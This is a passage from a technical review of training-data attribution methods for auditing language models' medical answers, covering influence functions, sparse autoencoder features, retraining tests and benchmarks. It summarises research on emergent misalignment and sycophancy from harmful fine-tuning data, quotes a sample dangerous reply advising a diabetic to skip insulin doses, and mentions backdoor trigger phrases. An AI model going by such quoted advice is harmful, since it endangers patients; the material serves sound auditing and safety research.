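| Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 60 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

These times are for one training record and one test question. Most of the remaining time is spent computing *s*, which a developer should be able to do once per audited answer and then reuse the result. Each further record would then take about half a second for Llama and one second for Qwen. Scoring 900 records, a tenth of the MedQA training set, would take about 7 minutes for Llama and 14 for Qwen, not counting the filter.

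At that speed, the one-point shortcut looks unnecessary. Averaging the derivatives at ten points along the path would add about 4 seconds per record for Llama and 9 for Qwen, and would bring the shares much closer to the exact ones. In the two-feature example, even one evaluation halfway along the path gives the exact shares, because both derivatives change at a constant rate.

Grosse and colleagues used the same exchange in 2023 to score all the input tokens of a text with two backward passes. Multiplying a feature by its derivative gives the effect of scaling that feature slightly, and Grosse and colleagues define the effect of an input word in the same way. Yu and colleagues in effect apply the input-token score to a middle layer instead of to the words. They did not compare their method with earlier ones, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder improves on scoring the question's words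 directly.

### From features back to words

An autoencoder computes features separately at each token, so the same feature can be active at several places in a text. To make a heatmap, Yu and colleagues multiply each feature's activation at a token by that feature's influence. Each token's colour shows which influential feature dominates there, and the colour's strength shows the size of the product.

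One test question was why the Earth's rotation makes Orion appear to change position in the sky. The most influential training record was a question about when stars appear to move. Feature 1338 highlighted "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky" in that record. In the warfarin case, an auditor might hope to see one feature highlight "warfarin", "paracetamol" and "safe" together.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these highlights are derived from the feature scores and can blur when several correlated words activate the same feature. A more serious problem is that a middle layer's state at one token already contains information from earlier tokens, so the last step, highlighting, reintroduces the dependence between words that they set out to avoid. For example, a feature active at "safe" may be responding to "warfarin" several words earlier, but the heatmap will colour "safe".

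They also scale the colours separately for each sentence, so a word in a sentence with almost no influence can be as bright as any in the record. Brightness can therefore be compared between sentences only with the underlying numbers.

An audit can also trace a feature instead of the answer itself. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a feature, or another direction in the model's internal state that represents a concept, and estimates which training records made it more active. A developer could choose a feature for reassurance about combining drugs and look for the records that strengthened it. The method ranks whole records, not words, but the ranking depends less on the exact wording of one answer. An auditor could use it to find the paracetamol record, then use a per-token method to narrow the search within that record.

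### Learning below the autoencoder

Because the calculation holds the lower layers fixed, the scores leave out any effect a record had on those layers. If fine-tuning led a lower layer to represent paracetamol and ibuprofen as nearly the same thing, that could be the real cause of the ibuprofen answer, but the paracetamol record's score would not reflect it.

The omission could be large. On OpenBookQA, Yu and colleagues placed the autoencoder about two-thirds of the way up both models. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread almost evenly across the layers. If the same held here, the calculation would miss more than half of a record's influence. But Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining in a much larger model, so the share could be quite different after fine-tuning.

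The choice of layers also affects which records rank highest. When Grosse and colleagues limited the calculation to the lower or upper third of the layers, the top records shared exact phrases with the answer. When they used the middle third, the top records covered the same theme in different words. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, also conclude that middle attention layers give better influence estimates than the first layers. A cut two-thirds of the way up discards most of the middle layers, so the scores may favour records worded like the answer.

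### How separate and stable the features are

Yu and colleagues justify using features on the grounds that they are only weakly correlated with one another. In the Llama model's original internal state, only 2% of pairs of entries had an absolute correlation below 0.1. The share was 98.7% for pairs of features from an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and 75.4% for the smaller autoencoder, with 2,048 features, that they preferred for readable heatmaps.

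Low correlation doesn't guarantee independence, and some of the low correlation comes from sparsity alone. Only 256 of the 16,384 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on 1.6% of tokens. If two such features are never active together, each rules out the other, yet their correlation is only about −0.02. Yu and colleagues accept that some features may still mix several concepts and that one concept may be spread over several features.

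A feature's effect can also vary with context. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature they studied in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the model's output scores. A feature for drug interactions might therefore make "avoid" more likely in one question and "safe" more likely in another. Yu and colleagues identify the most important features for an answer by averaging each feature's influence over all the retained records, which could hide such reversals.

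Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random starting values can also learn different features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five of the ten models they tested, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Among the top features, 6% recurred for Qwen-2.5-7B and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B.

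Delisle and Tan trace the problem to the single direction that dominates the internal state. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run produces a different one. When they removed the direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards, the share of top features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about features in general, finding that stable features carry most of the information relevant to predictions, while unstable ones individually matter little. The two results are compatible because the failure Delisle and Tan describe mainly affects the top-ranked features, but those are the ones an auditor reads first.

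Yu and colleagues use TopK autoencoders on smaller models from the same two families. Before the autoencoder was applied, the average correlation between entries of the Llama model's internal state was 0.82, which suggests that one direction dominates there as well. Yu and colleagues do not report whether their influential features recur in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. A developer could train one and check whether the same words are highlighted in the paracetamol record.

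## How attribution to training data is tested

Researchers can test influence scores by changing the training data and retraining, or by using a fact whose source they already know.

Judging whether the top-ranked texts look relevant does not test attribution. A plain text search would also return relevant-looking texts, and a text such as the paracetamol record can influence an answer without looking relevant.

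| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one example and retrain | The score predicts that example's effect | Effects that appear only when several examples go together |
| Leave out random groups and retrain | The scores, added up, rank the effects of different groups | Whether the few top-ranked examples are right |
| Plant a source, or train with and without a property | The method finds texts that taught the model something | How well it works on facts that nobody planted or isolated |
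| Remove the top-ranked examples and retrain | Those examples mattered as a group | Which of them mattered, and what else did |
| Mask latent features | The features affect the answer in the finished model | Which training examples created the features |
| Compare methods or training runs | The result does not depend on one method or run | Whether the result is correct |

### Removing the top-ranked texts

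Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether texts that lack a grammatical pattern can still teach it. They trained five small language models on Wikipedia sentences and measured how often each model preferred correct grammar on 15 patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model without those sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order.

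For every pattern and every model, removing the sentences picked by influence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test questions lowered accuracy less than removing those picked by influence. In the five cases where the corpus had enough sentences containing the pattern itself, removing 60,000 of them also had a smaller effect, although Dai and colleagues picked these at random rather than by influence.

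The comparison groups make this convincing. Losing data can make any model slightly worse, so a drop after removing suspect texts means little unless removing other texts does less harm. Dai and colleagues also checked that the sentences they removed were not just generally useful ones. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern, but by only 0.3 on other patterns.

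### Leaving out one example

Random differences between training runs can hide the effect of leaving out a single example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this noise in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by repeating the same run with the same data order but leaving the example out of one update.

Deng and colleagues used this test on trajectory-based methods, which follow training step by step, as unrolled differentiation does. Earlier versions assumed that each step only moves the parameters against the gradient. Most developers use AdamW, a training procedure that also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Leaving out an example therefore changes later steps in ways the earlier versions miss, so they derived a version that follows AdamW.

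The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects. It is 1 if the examples are in the same order by both measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Model | Learning rate | Older method | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
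| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Larger steps make the straight-line estimates less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of training. This makes examples from early in a run harder to score than later ones. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On small image classifiers, its estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. If it worked as well on language models, an auditor could use it to set aside unreliable scores.

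These methods need a record of the training run, which a hospital that buys a finished model won't have. The test is also narrow because it leaves an example out of only one update. If a developer trains on the fine-tuning data four times, the paracetamol record is still used in three other updates.

### Leaving out random groups

The linear datamodeling score tests many examples at once. Researchers train a model on each of several random subsets of the data, then check whether the influence scores predict which subsets give the best results. *FrED* (2026) describes the calculation, which comes to this:

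$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here *S*ⱼ is one of *m* subsets, *θ*(*S*ⱼ) is the model trained on it, and *f* is the output of interest, such as the loss on answer *q* with its sign reversed. The score of training example *i* is *τ*ᵢ, and *ρ* is the rank correlation.

The model with four hospital stays shows how this works. Its influence scores were +2, +1, 0 and −3 for the stays of 1, 2, 3 and 6 days, and the test patient stayed 2 days. Training on each possible pair gives:

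| Stays kept | Sum of scores | Model's prediction | Actual test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 6 | −1 | 3.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 and 6 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 6 | −3 | 4.5 | 3.125 |

The linear datamodeling score is high, at 0.90, but choosing the pair with the highest individual scores gives the wrong answer. The 1-day and 2-day stays are the most helpful individually, but the 1-day and 3-day stays are the best pair because they average to exactly 2. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that examples can interact in different ways and still have the same individual scores, so this test cannot distinguish between those cases.

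Random subsets are also a poor test of a cause spread over many texts. If each subset keeps a random half of the data, it will contain about half of the several hundred forum posts about sore knees, so the researchers would never see what the model says without any of them.

Retraining takes so much compute that the test is limited to small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* reports linear datamodeling scores for GPT-2, but for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters it measures agreement with EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, versions of the methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have higher linear datamodeling scores, with a correlation of 0.95 when agreement was measured near the top of the ranking. Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable basis for choosing how to compress gradients, but it cannot reveal an error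 that EK-FAC itself makes on a large model.

### Planting a known source

Researchers can avoid retraining for every test by teaching a model something it could not have learned elsewhere. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They then asked the model about each fact in wording that no training document used. If 50 documents stated the fact, the researchers counted how many of them the attribution method ranked in its top 50.

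Sources were harder to find when several documents stated the same fact. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature, found about 90% of the sources when one document stated each fact, but under 10% when 50 did. The share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added documents that copied the question's format but were about other functions, TRAK found almost none of the sources. BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

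Yu, Wang and colleagues trace the failures to two choices that developers can change. The usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the finished model already predicts confidently. They replace it with a loss based on the odds of the correct token, where *p* is the token's probability:

$$L_{\text{odds}}=-\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

If the model gives "safe" in the paracetamol record a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient at that token is only 1% of the odds-based gradient. The word most likely to explain the ibuprofen answer therefore adds almost nothing to the score. The choice of loss also affects which tokens are highlighted. In one document, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of irrelevant items, while the odds-based loss gave higher scores to the words that determined the answer.

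The other problem is that averaging over the whole document makes a few important tokens hard to detect among many unimportant ones. Using the odds-based loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the share found by plain gradient similarity rose from 1% to 100% with both changes, but only to 30% to 35% with either one alone.

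The benefit was smaller but still large when the researchers removed top-ranked documents from a separate factual dataset and retrained. With the most documents removed, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Nearly all of this benefit came from the odds-based loss. The tests cover only one-token answers, so they provide little evidence about a paragraph of medical advice.

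FakeWiki contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine language models on the articles and on reworded versions, then asked the models questions about the articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer. A medical equivalent would be a page about warfarin with its warning about ibuprofen removed.

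The researchers tested eleven search methods but no influence functions. They also tested SteerFuse, which combines text search with the model's internal states, and a scoring model they had trained on questions with known sources. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a correct source ranked in the top ten. The averages include three more kinds of disguised question.

| Question | Best search method | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
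|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average of all five kinds | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The weak results for indirect questions matter in medicine because a doctor may describe a patient without naming the interaction that makes a drug dangerous. The trained scorer also learned from 80% of the articles, with the correct source supplied for each question, and an auditor would rarely have such examples for a real dataset. The researchers caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

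### Training with and without a property

Planted facts are artificial, so Sindlinger and colleagues isolated things that models learn from ordinary text. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models after removing the sentences that contained a chosen property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. The correct answers to these questions depended on the removed sentences, which a good attribution method should therefore rank highly.

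The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two entities, such as Paris and France. The researchers trained the models on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used a separate model for facts in Wikipedia. To focus on the property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods.

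| Property | Best influence method | Word matching (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | At most 35% | Lower |
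| Facts, Wikipedia | At most 26% | Lower |

Word matching did poorly on facts partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence that mentions France scores well. Word matching improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

The results for facts are the most relevant to medicine, since a drug interaction also links two entities. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. An auditor investigating the ibuprofen answer can therefore expect many texts that mention ibuprofen or warfarin but not both.

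Some of those texts may be real causes. For less common entities, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that named only one of the two, yet they counted such sentences as misses, so 26% and 35% may understate how well the methods work. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

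K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was generally the weakest. The evidence on facts is limited because removing the relevant sentences made the models forget few facts, and only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia qualified for the test. The researchers also trained each model only once. They warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unwarranted blame.

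### The negative study of 2024

An earlier study suggested that influence functions barely work on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then used influence functions to rank the examples by their effect on a harmful reply. The top-ranked example was harmful in 82.5% to 95% of cases when half the training examples were harmful, but in only 0.1% to 21.2% when 8% were. Comparing the model's internal states for the reply and each training example succeeded at least 96% of the time. Tests with categories of text and with hidden trigger phrases gave broadly similar results.

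Later work confirmed that standard influence scores can miss a small number of relevant records among many others. The alternative, comparing internal states, did poorly throughout the tests with invented functions and rules, where irrelevant documents could closely resemble the question. Similarity was enough to find the harmful examples in the 2024 study because they were very different from the harmless ones.

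Li, Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures: poor approximation of the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The third is the least convincing, because they showed only that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters about the same distance. An influence score also depends on direction, which can differ completely. The success of the odds-based loss suggests that at least some of the failures came from how developers computed the scores. Dai and colleagues' retraining results also show that influence functions can find texts that matter, at least in small models.

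### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on each of five tasks and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

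Full rankings from different families of methods had little in common. The researchers also took pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, a test in which guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on text embeddings. The pattern changed little across models.

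Even the higher figures may overstate agreement. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each question, and that weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would get a perfect score, even though the reversed list would be useless to an auditor. This may be why simple gradient comparisons predicted curvature-corrected scores well in pairs although their full rankings barely correlated.

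Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the top-ranked documents, so their results do not show which family of methods is right. Agreement between methods would not prove them right either, because they can share a flaw. But they warn that when methods disagree this much, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports a claim, even after others had failed to support it.

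For example, the company that fine-tuned the model might prefer to blame the forum posts, which another firm had used in pretraining, instead of its own paracetamol record. It could try all 12 methods and report only one that ranked the posts above the record. Each number in its report could be correct, and a hospital that saw only that report couldn't tell that the company had left out the other results.

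### Choosing a method for an audit

An auditor should choose the attribution method before applying it to the real error, and report every method tried. For a fine-tuned model, the best way to choose is to test the methods on a copy. The developer could add invented interactions between made-up drugs to the copy's training data, each in several differently worded records, along with look-alike records that name the same drugs but omit the interaction. The auditor would then see which method finds the records that state the interaction, in data of the same length and format as the real training data.

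EK-FAC with the odds-based loss is a sensible first candidate because it did well in tests where researchers removed documents and retrained the model. Word matching should be run alongside it, since it takes little compute and sometimes does better. In the ibuprofen case, the auditor knows the wrong reply and the correct one, so they can rank records by the difference in their influence on the two replies, as Sindlinger and colleagues did.

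The auditor should then ask for the model to be retrained under four conditions: with all the data, without the top-ranked records, without the same number of randomly chosen records, and without the same number chosen by word matching. If one run takes an hour, five runs of each condition, with different random starts, would take 20 hours. If the wrong answer becomes clearly less common only when the top-ranked records are missing, the auditor has good evidence that those records contributed to it. If it is just as common in all four conditions, the ranking has not identified the cause. Few auditors could repeat this test for pretraining, so a highly ranked forum post in the pretraining data would usually remain an unconfirmed lead.

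## Results on medical question answering and medical advice

Few researchers have applied training-data attribution to medical data, and none appears to have shown that removing the top-ranked records changes a model's answer to a medical question. Yu, Ghosal and Gan have done the most detailed work on medical exam questions. Their method scores latent features and then highlights words. They designed it for audits in healthcare but tested it mainly on general knowledge.

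| Dataset | Subject | What Yu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | School science | Accuracy, masking tests, a comparison of layers, correlations between features, three worked cases |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Accuracy, masking tests, a comparison of layers |
| MedQA | Medical exams | A comparison of layers, one worked case |

The two models are small, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 42.0% to 72.8% and Qwen's from 69.4% to 77.6%. The accuracy tables leave out MedQA, so it is unclear how well either model answers medical questions.

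Inserting an autoencoder usually reduced accuracy least in the middle layers of the network, but the best layer differed between models and datasets. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the layer comparison on its own model. The comparison helps with setting up the method but does not test whether the method finds the right training records.

### Masking the highest-scoring features

The main evidence for the method is a masking test. For each question, Yu and colleagues averaged every feature's influence over the training records that passed their filter:

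$$s_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{ik}$$

Here *I*ᵢₖ is the influence score of feature *k* in training record *i*, and *N* is the number of records. They ranked the features by *s*ₖ, switched off the top 25 to 200 and checked whether the model changed its answer. They also tested keeping only the top features. For comparison, they ranked features by activation strength, by activation frequency, and at random.

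On both models and both general-knowledge datasets, switching off the features ranked by influence did the most damage, and keeping only those features preserved the most answers. The comparison rankings appear only in graphs, but a table gives exact results for the influence ranking on OpenBookQA with the Llama model:

| Features switched off | Answers changed, layer 10 | Rise in loss, layer 10 | Answers changed, layer 13 | Rise in loss, layer 13 |
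|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4% | 0.65 | 18.2% | 0.29 |
| 25 | 55.8% | 1.39 | 35.4% | 0.85 |
| 50 | 64.6% | 2.15 | 46.0% | 2.15 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 8.27 | 65.6% | 4.45 |
| 200 | 100% | 9.49 | 86.2% | 10.34 |

The results for small numbers of features are the most informative. Switching off ten features changed 38% of answers, which is a large effect. The 96% figure is harder to interpret, because a model guessing at random among OpenBookQA's four options would change its answer only 75% of the time. The loss rose by 8.27, which means the probability of the correct answer typically fell by a factor of about 3,900, to far below the 25% that guessing would give. Switching off 100 features probably leaves the upper layers with an internal state unlike any that occurred in training, so the model may be malfunctioning rather than just missing information.

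The test shows that the features affect the answer, but it cannot show that the method found the right training records, because swapping records leaves the average *s*ₖ unchanged. If a programming error exchanged the scores of a record about asthma and a record about skin cancer, the method would name the wrong record as the source, but the top features and every number in the table would be the same.

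A ranking that ignores the training data might also do as well as the influence ranking in the masking test. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) scores each feature of a clinical model by its activation and its direct effect on the prediction. The researchers checked these scores on 30 documents by switching off about 180 features in each, one at a time. The scores are easy to compute but rough, with an error that averaged 38% of the typical effect. If they matched the influence ranking in the masking test, the test would provide no evidence about training data. Yu and colleagues did not include this comparison.

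The OpenBookQA results also cannot substitute for results on MedQA. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), interfering with neurons in six medical models lowered their accuracy on MedQA by 6 to 28 percentage points, but by at most 5 on two other sets of medical questions. If the effect varies that much within medicine, it could easily differ between school science and medical exams.

### The wheezing child

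The one MedQA case concerns an eight-year-old with shortness of breath and a dry cough after an environmental exposure. The child wheezes at the end of each breath out. The correct answer is the terminal bronchioles, which are among the smallest airways. The Qwen model got this question wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

The method's top-ranked training record is a question about severe asthma that asks for a classic physical finding. The answer is pulsus paradoxus, an unusually large drop in blood pressure when the patient breathes in. Yu and colleagues report that, in both questions, the influential features were active on words about wheezing, reduced airflow and difficulty breathing. They conclude that the method can connect questions through a shared medical idea without matching their exact wording.

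The match is medically sensible, but a search for similar questions would probably also return one about asthma. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score can come from a feature that happens to occur alongside the one being studied. This score could reflect the symptoms, the style of the exam question or something the model learned about small airways. The training record's answer is about blood pressure, not which airways are narrowed.

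One general-knowledge case shows that shared words can easily produce a match. For a question about why frilled sharks and angler fish count as deep-sea animals, the method retrieved a training record mainly because the record's answer choices included "angler fish". The highlights became more focused when Yu and colleagues added a short explanation to the record. They say this change needs further investigation.

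They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only after fine-tuning, so that the explanation would concern something learned from the fine-tuning data. But a small model can switch to the right option by luck, or because fine-tuning taught it how to answer exam questions in general, and then no single record would explain the change. An auditor would usually need to explain a wrong answer, such as the one about ibuprofen, and none of the cases does that.

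### Missing comparisons

Retraining the model without the asthma record would have been a direct test. Fine-tuning a model of this size on about 9,000 short records should take less than an hour on one modern processor, and the project had a grant of 32,000 processor-hours. The researchers could also have removed all the asthma questions together, in case the model had learned the same thing from several of them. They acknowledge that their scores are not equivalent to retraining without a record and may miss changes such as the formation of new features.

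Yu and colleagues did not compare their method with standard attribution methods either. They explain that most earlier methods rank whole training examples, while theirs scores features inside the model, so the usual tests do not transfer directly. This is a fair reason for not comparing feature scores, but the method also gives each record a total score (44.27 for the top record in the Orion case). Researchers could remove the records with the highest totals, retrain the model, and compare the result with what happens when they instead remove the records chosen by EK-FAC or word matching.

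The features used for MedQA were also probably more correlated than the 98.7% figure for nearly uncorrelated pairs suggests. That figure came from an OpenBookQA autoencoder with 16,384 features, whereas Yu and colleagues used only 512 for MedQA. With 64 of those active at once, an average feature was active on one token in eight. The 2,048-feature autoencoder had the same proportion of features active, so its figure of 75.4% is probably a better guide.

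The MedQA autoencoder has 512 features, a third of the 1,536 numbers Qwen uses to represent each token. With so few features for the whole of medicine, many must cover several concepts. Yu and colleagues chose a small autoencoder partly to save time, but the derivative swap largely removes that reason.

No clinician assessed the highlights. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) instead asked ChatGPT-5.1 to rate word-level explanations of dementia predictions. ChatGPT rated explanations made with a sparse autoencoder as clearer than those made without one. The researchers describe these ratings as a measure of relative interpretability, which cannot replace a test with clinicians. A clear explanation can still be unfaithful.

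### An earlier analysis of MedQA

In *Hippocrates*, Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues (2024) had already tried influence functions on a medical model with seven billion parameters. They could not store gradients for all 700,000 training examples, so they selected the 1,000 MedQA training questions most similar in wording to the test questions and scored those with DataInf.

The one published example is a test question about a four-week-old girl with jaundice and pale stools. The answer is biliary atresia, a blockage of the bile ducts. The most influential training question describes a ten-month-old girl with a urinary tract infection who needs an ultrasound of the kidneys and bladder. The least influential describes a 35-year-old woman with repeated episodes of panic.

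Acikgoz and colleagues note that the top-ranked question shares medical terms with the test question, while the bottom-ranked one shares none. But the infants in the top-ranked and test questions have different diseases, and the question about the infection contains nothing obviously relevant to bile ducts. Much of what the two questions share is standard exam material, such as growth percentiles, vital signs and laboratory results. Training on the top-ranked question might still have affected the answer, for instance by helping the model learn to interpret such a list, but the researchers did not retrain the model to check. They called the work a small-scale qualitative analysis.

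### Removing bad medical advice

Kowal and colleagues did retrain models after removing medical records, but they measured emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. One of their four datasets consists of medical advice, half of it sound and half dangerous. In one dangerous reply, a patient with diabetes is told that skipping every third dose of insulin could help.

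They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the training records, removed the top or bottom of the ranking and trained again. Another language model then scored the new models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". The four ranking methods differ greatly in speed:

| Method | How it scores a training record | Time for 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of the model's own harmful replies | 1,161 seconds |
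| Concept Influence | Effect on a direction in the model's internal state that represents "evil" | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | How much further the record's reply lies along that direction than the model's own reply | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | How far the record's reply lies along that direction | 57 seconds |

The times for the top two methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian. The bottom two methods do not need it and can run before fine-tuning.

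Removing the highest-scoring records substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Models trained only on the top 10% to 20% were sometimes more "evil" than models trained on everything. With insecure computer code, for example, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. On medical advice, the two faster methods also outperformed influence functions, and projection difference reduced sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the most in Qwen. The medical scores appear only in graphs, so their exact values are uncertain.

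In a separate test on ordinary chat data, training on the full dataset raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as the one trained on the full dataset.

These retraining results are better evidence than a list of plausible matches. But the judge scored general harmfulness, so the results do not show that removing records would correct a specific medical error. The dangerous advice was also fairly obvious, and a doctor or an automatic content filter could have found much of it without attribution. A filter would pass the paracetamol record, though, because its advice is sound.

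*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes two results that make this comparison more pressing. In a 2025 experiment, removing the records ranked highest by attribution reduced misalignment about as much as removing those flagged by a safety classifier. In a 2026 experiment on the OLMo 3 model, researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of fine-tuning documents for seven behaviours. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing random documents.

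Attribution may still help identify which harmful records cause the most misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that attribution can estimate these differences, which a filter that only labels records as safe or unsafe would miss. The most damaging examples also varied between models, so a developer who fine-tunes a new model on the same data would have to repeat the analysis.

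*Correct, Don't Delete* replaces bad answers with corrected ones before training, as an alternative to deleting them. It studies a model trained on equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless chat.

### Tests of highlighted words in medical text

Input attribution is easier to test than training-data attribution because researchers can mask words in the input without retraining. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested it on a model that judges whether a medical study used rigorous methods. They masked the words that each explanation ranked highest, one after another, and averaged the fall in the model's predicted probability:

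$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\big)$$

*P*(*x*) is the probability for the original text, and *P*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾) is the probability after masking the top *i* words. If masking one word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and masking two lowers it to 0.3, the score is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. The researchers adapted the formula to include words that count against rigour.

On 200 studies, SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients scored 0.225, and both highlighted sensible words such as "randomized" and "blind". GPT-4o scored only 0.025 to 0.029, even though it could mask words and test how the prediction changed before writing its own explanation. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do better.

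The comparison between SHAP and integrated gradients is more relevant to audits. The two methods had almost identical faithfulness scores, but their scores for individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.37. Two heatmaps can therefore score equally well on the same masking test while highlighting different words. The same could happen with words in a training record, so a good masking result would not prove that the highlighted tokens were the only explanation, or the best one.

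*TT-XAI* (2025) applied a similar test to a model that predicts long hospital stays. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by removing words and observing how the prediction changes, produced more faithful highlights when it considered only keywords and clinical terms. The average probability after deletion was 0.668 with this restriction and 0.742 without it (lower is better). The test used only 20 patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly.

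### A benchmark for medical attribution

*Reverse Probing* (2026) describes testing the faithfulness of individual tokens in clinical text as an open problem. A benchmark for tracing answers to training data would need wrong answers with known causes, and retraining would have to be affordable. Tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues are a useful starting point. They used invented facts, kept the training procedure fixed and changed one property of the data at a time.

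The organisers could fine-tune an open model with one to eight billion parameters on about 10,000 synthetic exam questions and patient conversations. They would plant errors about invented drugs in three ways:

- Some records state a falsehood, such as that two drugs are safe together when the rest of the data warn against the combination.
- Some groups of records recommend a drug and never mention its interactions, like the forum posts about sore knees.
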